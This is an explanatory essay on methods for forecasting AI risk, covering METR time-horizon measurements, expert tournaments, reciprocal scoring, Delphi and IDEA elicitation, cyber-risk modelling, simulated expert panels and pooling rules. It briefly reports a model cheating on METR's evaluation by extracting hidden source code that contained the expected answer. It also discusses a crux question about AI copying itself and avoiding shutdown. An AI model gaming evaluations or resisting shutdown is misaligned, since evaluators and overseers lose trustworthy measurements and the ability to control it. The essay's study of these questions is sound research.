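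Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the longest 80 per cent horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

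The panel expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, which would mean doubling about every seven months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon on METR's chart had been doubling roughly every four months. Extending that trend from 1.5 hours gives about 6.4 hours, so the panel expected a marked slowdown. The 2022 participants made the same error on AI benchmarks.

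METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Faisal reports from it that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The working-week figure comes without a success rate, so it can't be compared directly with forecasts of the 80 per cent horizon. The May figure is the closest match for those forecasts. But METR has found very similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent success rates. If the 80 per cent horizon also doubles every 3.6 months from May, it will be nearly 14 hours by the end of December, about four times the experts' median forecast.

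People who work on these measurements have also underestimated AI progress. A METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and a month later wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence) that the software engineering forecasts already seemed "much too conservative".

Even a question with a deadline a few months away can be hard to resolve if the test it depends on stops giving reliable measurements. METR warns that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in May. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). Later that month, the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how evaluators treated cheating. METR's evaluation of that model (2026) describes, for example, how it extracted hidden source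 code that contained the expected answer.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The May figure of 3.1 hours could therefore be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more secure than any single figure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples differ in difficulty. For the 26 AI systems in that analysis, the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

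A correct forecast of METR's number could still be a poor forecast of what AI does at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used other benchmark scores to estimate an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. According to Faisal's summary of Naam's results, data from inside two AI companies put the horizon for tasks their own staff assign at only about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI after an adjustment. Naam discusses the objection that some of those tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the workplace figures. The gap is still large enough to matter for risk assessment. The panel probably underestimated METR's figure, but it could also have overestimated how much ordinary research AI can do without help.

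### Questions that resolve too late

None of these results measures the accuracy of anyone's estimate of extinction by 2100. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) describes the subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

Researchers can check a few old long-range forecasts. *Long range subjective probability* scores predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, some of which could not be fully resolved until 2022. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting which borders would move. So expertise can still improve forecasts over 25 years on some subjects. But the researchers chose slow-moving variables with known causes to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and AI progress has neither property. Anyone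 who wants to test forecasts of AI risk before 2100 has to use a substitute for the outcome, and each substitute requires an assumption.

### Short-run accuracy as a substitute

The simplest substitute is to find out who forecasts well over a few years and give more weight to their views about the century. This assumes that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

The 2022 tournament was partly designed to look for such a link. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter. Therefore, giving accurate participants more weight would have done little to settle the dispute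 over extinction.

One possible explanation for this null result is that the short-run questions were a poor test of skill. There were only 38, and many were about events that nearly everybody expected not to happen. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, but luck accounts for 70 per cent of the variation in people's scores. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the researchers could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3.

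The participants may also have been too similar in skill for the study to easily show what difference skill makes. Most had either a strong forecasting record or years of specialist training.

The disagreement about extinction may instead have little to do with anything that happened between 2022 and 2025. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about whether governments could contain a dangerous system in 2060. If so, better short-run questions would have to be ones that worried and unworried people answer differently. A few of the tournament's next questions, which resolve in 2030, may qualify. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9 per cent.

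The null result gives no reason to prefer high or low estimates of extinction risk, though it doesn't show that they are equally likely to be right. A clear correlation would have helped, but people who are good at predicting the next three years may not be good at predicting the next 75.

The experts' better results on AI benchmarks don't settle the dispute either, because judging the speed of AI progress is separate from judging how dangerous it will be.

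### Conditional questions

Conditional questions make the connection between the two judgements explicit. An organiser asks for the probability of a catastrophe if some earlier event happens, and again if it doesn't. In a simplified version with two scenarios, a forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, 2 per cent if it is slow, and a 25 per cent chance that it will be rapid. The forecaster's overall estimate should then be

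0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If progress is rapid, the forecaster should move to 10 per cent. Someone who had committed to these numbers and still said 4 per cent in 2030 would have to explain what else had changed. This makes evasion harder, and the question about the speed of progress can be scored. But the 10 and 2 per cent estimates remain untested, so the method relies on people knowing what the early event would imply.

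Conditional questions are even more likely to mislead when the condition is a policy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use the example of a government that may require people to wear masks in a pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so the difference between the expected number of deaths with and without a mandate can't be read as the effect of masks.

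Suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be severe or mild. Without a mandate, a severe one kills 600,000 people and a mild one 200,000, and a mandate cuts deaths by a tenth in either case. The government will impose one with a probability of 80 per cent if the pandemic is severe and 20 per cent if it is mild. The expected deaths are then:

- with a mandate, 0.8 × 540,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 468,000;
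- without a mandate, 0.2 × 600,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 280,000.

A forecaster who knows all this should predict far more deaths if there is a mandate, even though the mandate saves lives. Forecasts about AI policy can mislead in the same way. If governments are likely to license AI developers only after a frightening accident, an honest forecaster may think catastrophe more likely with licences than without them, even if licences reduce the danger.

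Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This removes the confusion about causes, but only one of the two worlds, with the policy or without it, will ever exist. Nobody can observe the difference between them, so the organisers need some other way to score the answers.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward forecasters when no outcome is available. Organisers recruit people with strong records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median answer.

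Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people who can't communicate would each expect the others to choose. On this view, forecasters who expect the others to aim for the truth should aim for it too.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in two studies. In the first, they randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to scoring against outcomes, using questions whose answers would become known. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group with no reason to feel accountable for its answers. In the second, panels of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The panels converged on a ranking of the policies that Karger and colleagues think stands up well in hindsight. The first study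 is stronger evidence because its forecasts could be checked against the true answers.

The prize can also reward a poor answer. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once everyone has settled on any one of these, nobody gains by changing. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if three things hold:

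- at least one forecaster, say Anna, always makes a serious effort, and the others know that somebody does;
- the prize is large enough to be worth the work;
- everybody believes that serious effort leads to the same answer.

The last condition is the hardest to meet for AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters still gave different answers about extinction after months of work. A forecaster who has to predict what other careful people will say must therefore guess whether they will answer more like the experts or the superforecasters.

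Private information is another difficulty. A forecaster who has read an obscure but important article should ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. This works for facts that anybody could look up, but less well for an unusual judgement, which other people may hear and reject.

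Reciprocal scoring therefore can't correct an error that the whole group shares. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 privately thought that AI had a 30 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025, while other superforecasters put it at about 2 per cent. Under reciprocal scoring, this person would have earned the most by also saying 2 per cent, whereas the Brier score would have rewarded them for saying 30. The outcome eventually exposed the group's mistake on that question, but no outcome will arrive in time to expose a mistake about extinction by 2100.

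The same problem applies to the earlier finding that the tournament's best predictors of other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe. People often guess that others think as they do, so those whose views are close to the median will tend to predict it well. Most participants gave low estimates, and the few very high ones were far from any group's median. The good predictors may therefore have had better judgement or just more typical opinions.

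## Structured methods for eliciting judgements

When organisers can't check long-range forecasts against outcomes, they can use structured procedures to try to prevent known kinds of error while people form their answers. These procedures control when participants see the evidence and each other's estimates, and how they state their uncertainty.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual sequence:

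1. Organisers send every expert the same briefing material.
2. Each expert privately gives estimates, with written reasons.
3. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary that shows where the experts agree, where they differ, and how the outliers explain themselves.
4. The experts revise their estimates, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers settle.

Private first estimates prevent people from anchoring on whoever speaks first. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague and easier to change one's mind without embarrassment. Written reasons reveal misunderstandings, such as one expert counting attempted cyberattacks and another only successful ones. Later rounds let people use facts they had missed.

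Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to conform, because participants still see what most of the group thinks. Suppose nine experts estimate 10 attacks a year, and a tenth estimates 30 after reading a relevant police report. If the nine read her reasons and move towards 30, the group has learned from the report. If she moves to 10 because she sees that she is the outlier, the experts agree more closely, but their estimates no longer reflect the report. Agreement after several rounds is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the participants' reasons explain why they changed their estimates.

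The method is also slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. A risk assessment of five US nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi procedure. Hemming and colleagues set it out in a 2018 guide, and analysts have since used it to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

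| Step | What the participants or organisers do | Error it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Experts read the background material, look for more evidence, and give private first estimates | Anchoring on other people's answers, or on the organisers' choice of evidence |
| Discuss | Experts compare anonymous estimates and talk through the differences with a facilitator | Misread questions and missed evidence |
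| Estimate | Each expert privately gives a second estimate | Pressure to agree in front of the group |
| Aggregate | Organisers combine the second estimates, usually by averaging | Random individual errors and the influence of the most forceful speaker |

In the standard Delphi method, experts communicate only through the facilitator's summaries. The IDEA protocol lets them talk to each other directly but doesn't require consensus.

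For an unknown quantity, such as the number of hospitals that ransomware will shut down next year, IDEA uses a four-step question:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
3. Realistically, what is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

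The order of the questions matters because of anchoring. People who give a best estimate first tend to adjust it too little when they then give a range. Rae and Alexander note that asking for the bounds first reduces this error. It also makes experts think of reasons why the number might be low, and then why it might be high, before they commit to a figure.

The fourth step deals with overconfidence. Experts who have to give a 90 per cent range usually make it too narrow. The four-step question lets them choose their own range and then state their confidence in it, and the organisers convert all the ranges to the same level of confidence. For example, an expert might give a lowest value of 20, a highest of 60 and a best estimate of 30, with 60 per cent confidence. To get a 90 per cent range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives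 a range of 15 to 75.

This conversion is only a rule of thumb, and it assumes the expert's stated confidence is about right. For the probability of a single event, IDEA usually leaves out the fourth step, because the event will either happen or not, and it is hard to say what 80 per cent confidence in a probability range would then mean.

### Better estimates or just more confidence

Rae and Alexander reviewed research from several fields to find out whether such procedures make risk estimates more accurate or only make people trust them more. They conclude that good elicitation can improve judgements, but that nobody has shown any benefit from the more elaborate methods.

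Structured methods distinguish an expert's knowledge of a subject from the ability to express it as a probability, and they mostly improve the latter. For example, experts become less overconfident after they practise on sample questions and see their results. But most of this evidence comes from questions whose answers the researchers already knew, so relying on it means assuming that the improvement carries over to forecasts. The expert must also know something useful to begin with. If an expert would be equally likely to give the same answers whether or not the predicted event was going to happen (a likelihood ratio of 1), a better questionnaire won't make those answers informative.

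Discussion may improve a group's judgements or make them worse. In a crossword, the right answer is usually obvious once somebody suggests it, so one person who finds it can persuade the rest. Risk estimates are harder to check, so a persuasive speaker may be wrong. Rae and Alexander cite the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle where the wrong solution often persuades more people than the right one. They think discussion works best when people focus on sharing information, hear minority views, and have time to reconsider afterwards. IDEA's private second estimate provides some of that time.

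The evidence for averaging several people's estimates is much stronger. Errors partly cancel out when some estimates are too high and others too low, but if everyone is wrong in the same direction, the average is no better than an estimate picked at random from the group. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that fuzzy logic, neural networks or other complicated ways of processing experts' answers do better than simple averaging. They mention a review that found more than thirty papers on shipping accidents in which expert opinions were fed into elaborate probability networks. Most of those papers claimed greater objectivity or less bias, but none provided evidence of greater accuracy.

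In Roger Cooke's "classical" method, organisers first test experts on questions to which only the organisers know the answers, then give more weight to those who do well. Critics say this may reward skill at expressing uncertainty rather than knowledge of the subject. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward that skill, and he sees no reason why it wouldn't carry over from the test questions to the subject itself. After 25 years the two sides still disagreed, which suggests that any elicitation method is hard to validate.

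Rae and Alexander worry mainly that a complicated procedure raises confidence faster than accuracy. It costs a lot, looks rigorous, and can hide that the experts are answering questions beyond their expertise. They want assessors to spend more effort describing how an accident could happen and how good the evidence is, and less on the final number. They also recommend treating disagreement between experts as information about how uncertain the matter is.

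A procedure may improve estimates of AI catastrophes even though nobody has been able to test it on them, but organisers can't cite its use as proof that their estimates are accurate.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The largest recent use of the Delphi method for AI is reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). A team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round. Participants needed at least two years' relevant work experience or three substantial research contributions.

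The experts considered 24 categories of risk, from toxic content to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Each person rated severity only for categories in which they claimed expertise, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new safeguards, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". In later rounds, the experts saw anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers before revising their own.

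For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome without new safeguards was at least 10 per cent. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Catastrophe without new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
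| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, so they don't show how far the average might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also say small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10 per cent threshold.

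They are less cautious when they discuss policy. They write that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and that the results call for significantly more action. Engineers who apply such limits to dams rely on estimates of how often dams will fail. If the Delphi figures aren't estimates of that kind, a figure above the limit shows that experts are alarmed, but it doesn't by itself show that the risk is intolerable.

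The effect of safeguards is also hard to interpret. The experts rated every risk lower when they assumed that governments and organisations would make pragmatic efforts, but people who have just rated a risk without safeguards can hardly rate it higher with them. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the safeguards short to avoid anchoring people on a particular budget, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

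### Why a forecasting panel gave a lower figure

A rough check is possible against the repeated forecasting panel that Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. If this second figure assumes that the event happens by 2050, as the institute's parallel figure for 2035 does, the implied chance by 2031 is

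0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.155

or roughly 15 per cent. (The median of each expert's own product might be somewhat different.) If the one in four doesn't carry that assumption, the chance by 2031 is simply 25 per cent.

The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5 per cent, and their threshold for deaths was more than a million rather than 50. The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the 24 risks must be at least that high. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues caution against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated. Some also overlap, since an AI model that helps somebody make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. But even the minimum of 21.5 per cent is above the panel's 15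 per cent for an event with a much lower threshold.

Differences in definition probably explain much of this. The panel counted only deaths and damage, whereas the Delphi scale covered ten kinds of harm, and an outcome could count as catastrophic on it without killing anyone, for example through "authoritarian lock-in" or a worldwide loss of privacy.

The panel's question also concerned a single event, whereas Delphi participants may have added up losses over five years. In 2025, victims told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to online crime, and the panel's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 even if AI progress is slow. Five years at that rate would come to $125 billion. AI is responsible for only part of this, but the FBI's figures also leave out most of the world. Someone who attributed much of global cybercrime to AI could reach the Delphi study's financial threshold without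 expecting any single disaster.

The financial scale also had a gap. "Severe" losses went up to $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones began at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose between them. Saeri and colleagues had raised the "catastrophic" threshold from $10 billion after trial participants pointed out that some existing harms exceeded it.

The Delphi figures are means, while the panel's are medians. In the AI Impacts survey, answers to the main extinction question had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16 per cent. If the Delphi answers were spread out in the same way, a mean of 21.5 per cent would correspond to a median of about 7 per cent. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can calculate the actual medians.

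The five-level answer scale, which the panel's question did not have, may also have raised the Delphi figures. An expert with little idea how bad a risk is might spread the 100 points fairly evenly over the levels, which would put about 20 per cent on catastrophe.

Finally, the studies surveyed different kinds of people. Saeri and colleagues note that their participants were risk specialists without forecasting records, that worried people may have been more likely to volunteer, and that each expert rated the areas they had chosen to work on. Forecasting skill alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though, because the panel's superforecasters put the probability of the event by 2050 at 70 per cent, higher than its experts' 62 per cent.

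The organisers could find out how much each difference matters by asking the Delphi participants the panel's exact question. If their median were close to 15 per cent, the definitions and the averaging would explain most of the gap. Until someone does this, the Delphi study is more useful for comparing risks than for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Even the comparison is rough, because different experts rated different risks and many of the intervals overlap.

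### From benchmark scores to cyberattacks

Experts can reason more concretely about narrower questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI turns test results into estimates of damage. For each type of attack, analysts estimate how many groups attempt it, how often each group tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. They first estimate these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI, then ask how a model with a given test score would change the estimates.

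Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected yearly damage is

50 × 20 × 0.05 × $2 million = $100 million

If experts think an AI model would let each group make 30 attempts and raise the success rate to 8 per cent, the expected damage becomes $240 million. Experts give a best estimate and a range for each number, and a simulation combines the ranges.

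In March 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues released a study on the link between AI models' test scores and attackers' success rates. According to Lorenz and Fritz, cybersecurity experts considered five tasks from Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises. For each task, they estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed in developing malware with the help of an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The organisers gave them a starting point of 25 per cent for an attacker without AI. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, measured by how long the first human team took to solve each one, so the estimates link a model's score to a probability of success.

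A companion study by Barrett and colleagues (2025) applies the full method to cyberattacks. In a ransomware scenario, experts estimated a series of quantities one after another.

This approach has advantages over asking for the chance of a catastrophe. A security engineer has relevant experience of each step, and other people can challenge a particular number. Murray and colleagues also point out that people can notice when a numerical prediction is wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the real figures don't change, someone has to explain the difference.

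But splitting up the problem introduces errors. If an attack has four steps, each with a true success rate of 70 per cent, the whole attack has about a 24 per cent chance of success. If experts put every step at 80 per cent, the result is about 41 per cent, so a small error shared across the steps becomes a large one. Rae and Alexander found mixed evidence on whether splitting up a risk improves forecasts. They warn that the analyst's list of steps may be wrong, and that experts may know more than the analyst about how the problem fits together. The list also doesn't cover an attacker who finds a new route.

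In the Cybench study, the 25 per cent starting point may also have acted as an anchor and kept estimates for weaker models close to it. Jackson and colleagues say it is difficult to get well-calibrated numbers from experts for another type of AI risk model, in which the chance of each step depends on earlier ones. Murray and colleagues think that simulating the combined ranges lets researchers draw overall conclusions with high confidence. That depends on the experts' ranges being wide enough, because any overconfidence in them carries through to the final result.

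### Panels simulated by language models

Few people know both AI and a field such as malware development well, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators. Lorenz and Fritz automate the whole Delphi process by having a language model play five experts with different backgrounds, each of whom gives an estimate with reasons. Another instance of the model acts as the facilitator and summarises the answers, and the simulated experts then revise their estimates.

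Lorenz and Fritz accept that they can't check the estimates that matter most, such as the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds, so they look for failures on related questions with known answers. They took three hacking benchmarks, hid one AI agent's result at a time, and had the simulated experts predict it from the other results. For panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predicted and actual success rates correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents.

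The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then removed information to see what the predictions relied on. On Cybench, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 when they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark. Adding back the agents' names restored most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark made little difference. So the simulated experts' predictions relied mainly on prior information about particular AI models. On one benchmark, the largest errors occurred when the hidden agent was better than all the agents shown. This is worrying for risk assessment, because the model that most needs assessing is often new and more capable than any before it.

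Lorenz and Fritz repeated three earlier studies with the simulated panels: one by Murray and colleagues, one by Barrett and colleagues, and one on how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. In these studies, too, the panels agreed with human experts on most quantities. They differed most on very long-range forecasts and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain.

This agreement suggests that a simulated panel can predict roughly what a human panel would say, but it doesn't show that either is right. Lorenz and Fritz treat it only as supporting evidence. Language models learn from reports and papers that human experts write and read, so both could make the same mistake. If the experts are guessing, a model that reproduces their guesses is no more informative. The benchmark tests show only that the models can predict test scores, which is easier than predicting what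 criminals will do with a new tool. Five characters played by one model are also much less independent than five people.

Simulated panels may be more valuable for testing the questions. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz noticed that human and simulated answers to one question consistently differed. They read the reasons given for the answers and found that the question didn't make clear what respondents should assume. When they asked it again with clearer wording, the estimates became consistent. Organisers could use simulated panels to find ambiguous questions before taking up months of experts' time.

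### Sceptics and worried experts work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, whereas members of a Delphi panel exchange reasons only through summaries. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one held in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the 2022 tournament. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. They found the worried participants, all experts in the field, through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. This group therefore represents a strongly held view rather than AI experts in general.

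The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and debating online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. The table shows the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
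| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The worried group's median fell by five percentage points, but many participants said the project's arguments were not why they changed their estimates. The two groups' final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

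This is less convergence than some other adversarial collaborations have produced. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. But many of those scholars could run experiments together, which is impossible for questions about the year 2100.

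Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and both thought it could eventually do great harm. The institute identified four main points on which they differed:

- how long it will take for AI to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI;
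- how well society will respond to the danger.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's estimates for 2100. Two people can expect a crux to bring them closer only if they disagree about the likely answer. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 20 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 1 per cent. The expert sees a 60 per cent chance that testers will find a certain dangerous ability in AI models by 2030, and would move to 24 per cent if they do and 14 per cent if they don't. The sceptic sees only a 10 per cent chance, and would move to 5.5 per cent if they do and 0.5 per cent if they don't. The 19-point gap between them would shrink to 18.5 points if testers find the ability and 13.5 if they don't.

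One of the best real cruxes was a similar question, whether METR or a comparable group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' answers implied that resolving it would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Economic effects and many measures of AI progress were not strong cruxes, though people often argue about them.

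Much of the disagreement came from more general beliefs. The sceptics thought sudden extinction was unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants expected a newcomer more intelligent than humans to be dangerous, because many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

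One reader of the results suggested that the worried participants relied on theory because they were predicting a break with the past, whereas sceptics could point out that nothing similar had happened before. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader thought that if such an argument does not persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough to be an exception. The 2022 tournament gives that view only limited support, because its superforecasters predicted progress on AI benchmarks less accurately than its experts did.

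For both groups, one of the most informative future events was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. That may be sensible, because a well-informed colleague's change of mind can be good evidence. But people who watch each other this way tend to change their views together, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same view independently.

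## Combining judgements and representing ignorance

The organisers of an expert panel usually want a single number, which they get by using a pooling rule, a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent. The table shows the results of three common pooling rules, and how each result changes if the most optimistic expert says one in a million instead of 0.1 per cent.

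| Pooling rule | Result | Result with the lower answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.0% |

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so 20 per cent becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An analyst finds the geometric mean of the five odds by multiplying them together and taking the fifth root, which gives 0.042, and then converts the result back into a probability. A government that promised to act on any risk above 10 per cent would act if its analysts used the arithmetic mean, but not if they used either of the other rules.

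### What each rule takes for granted

An analyst who uses the mean in effect assumes that one of the five experts is right and that each is equally likely to be the one. High answers then dominate the result, with the expert who said 50 per cent contributing 10 of the 15.2 percentage points. That much influence is reasonable if the expert may have understood a danger the others missed, but not if they answered carelessly.

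The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from it. The expert who said 50 per cent could have said 6 per cent without changing it. This protects the result from wild answers, but it also discards whatever the experts with extreme answers know. The medians for a set of outcomes may also fail to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose three experts each give 80 per cent to a different one of three outcomes and 10 per cent to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is then 10 per cent, and the three medians add up to only 30 per cent.

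The geometric mean of odds gives a drop from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent about the same weight as a drop from 50 to 9 per cent, because both divide the odds by about ten. That makes sense only if experts choose their small numbers carefully. The public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of 600,000 when researchers changed the question format, and this method would carry all of such a fall into the combined estimate. A single answer of zero makes the combined estimate zero, regardless of the other answers.

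The main attraction of this rule is that it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before the analyst pools their answers or the analyst pools first and updates the result. Suppose all five experts learn of a test result with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds rises to 11.2 per cent in either order. The arithmetic mean of probabilities gives 27 per cent if the experts update first and 35 per cent if the analyst pools first. Statisticians call a rule whose result does not depend on the order "externally Bayesian".

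If every expert says 5 per cent, all three rules give 5 per cent. This is right when the experts have seen the same evidence, but too low when each has found different evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 1 per cent, and each moves to 5 per cent after finding separate evidence of danger. Each discovery has a likelihood ratio of about 5.2. Someone who knew of both would multiply the ratios and get about 22 per cent. An analyst therefore has to know how much the experts' evidence overlaps before choosing a rule.

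### Why 2,778 answers may be worth ten

If n people make independent errors with the same variance, the variance of their average error is that variance divided by n. If the errors of every two people have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, which statisticians call a design effect. The n judgements then carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

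n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 25 answers are worth | 100 answers are worth | 2,778 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

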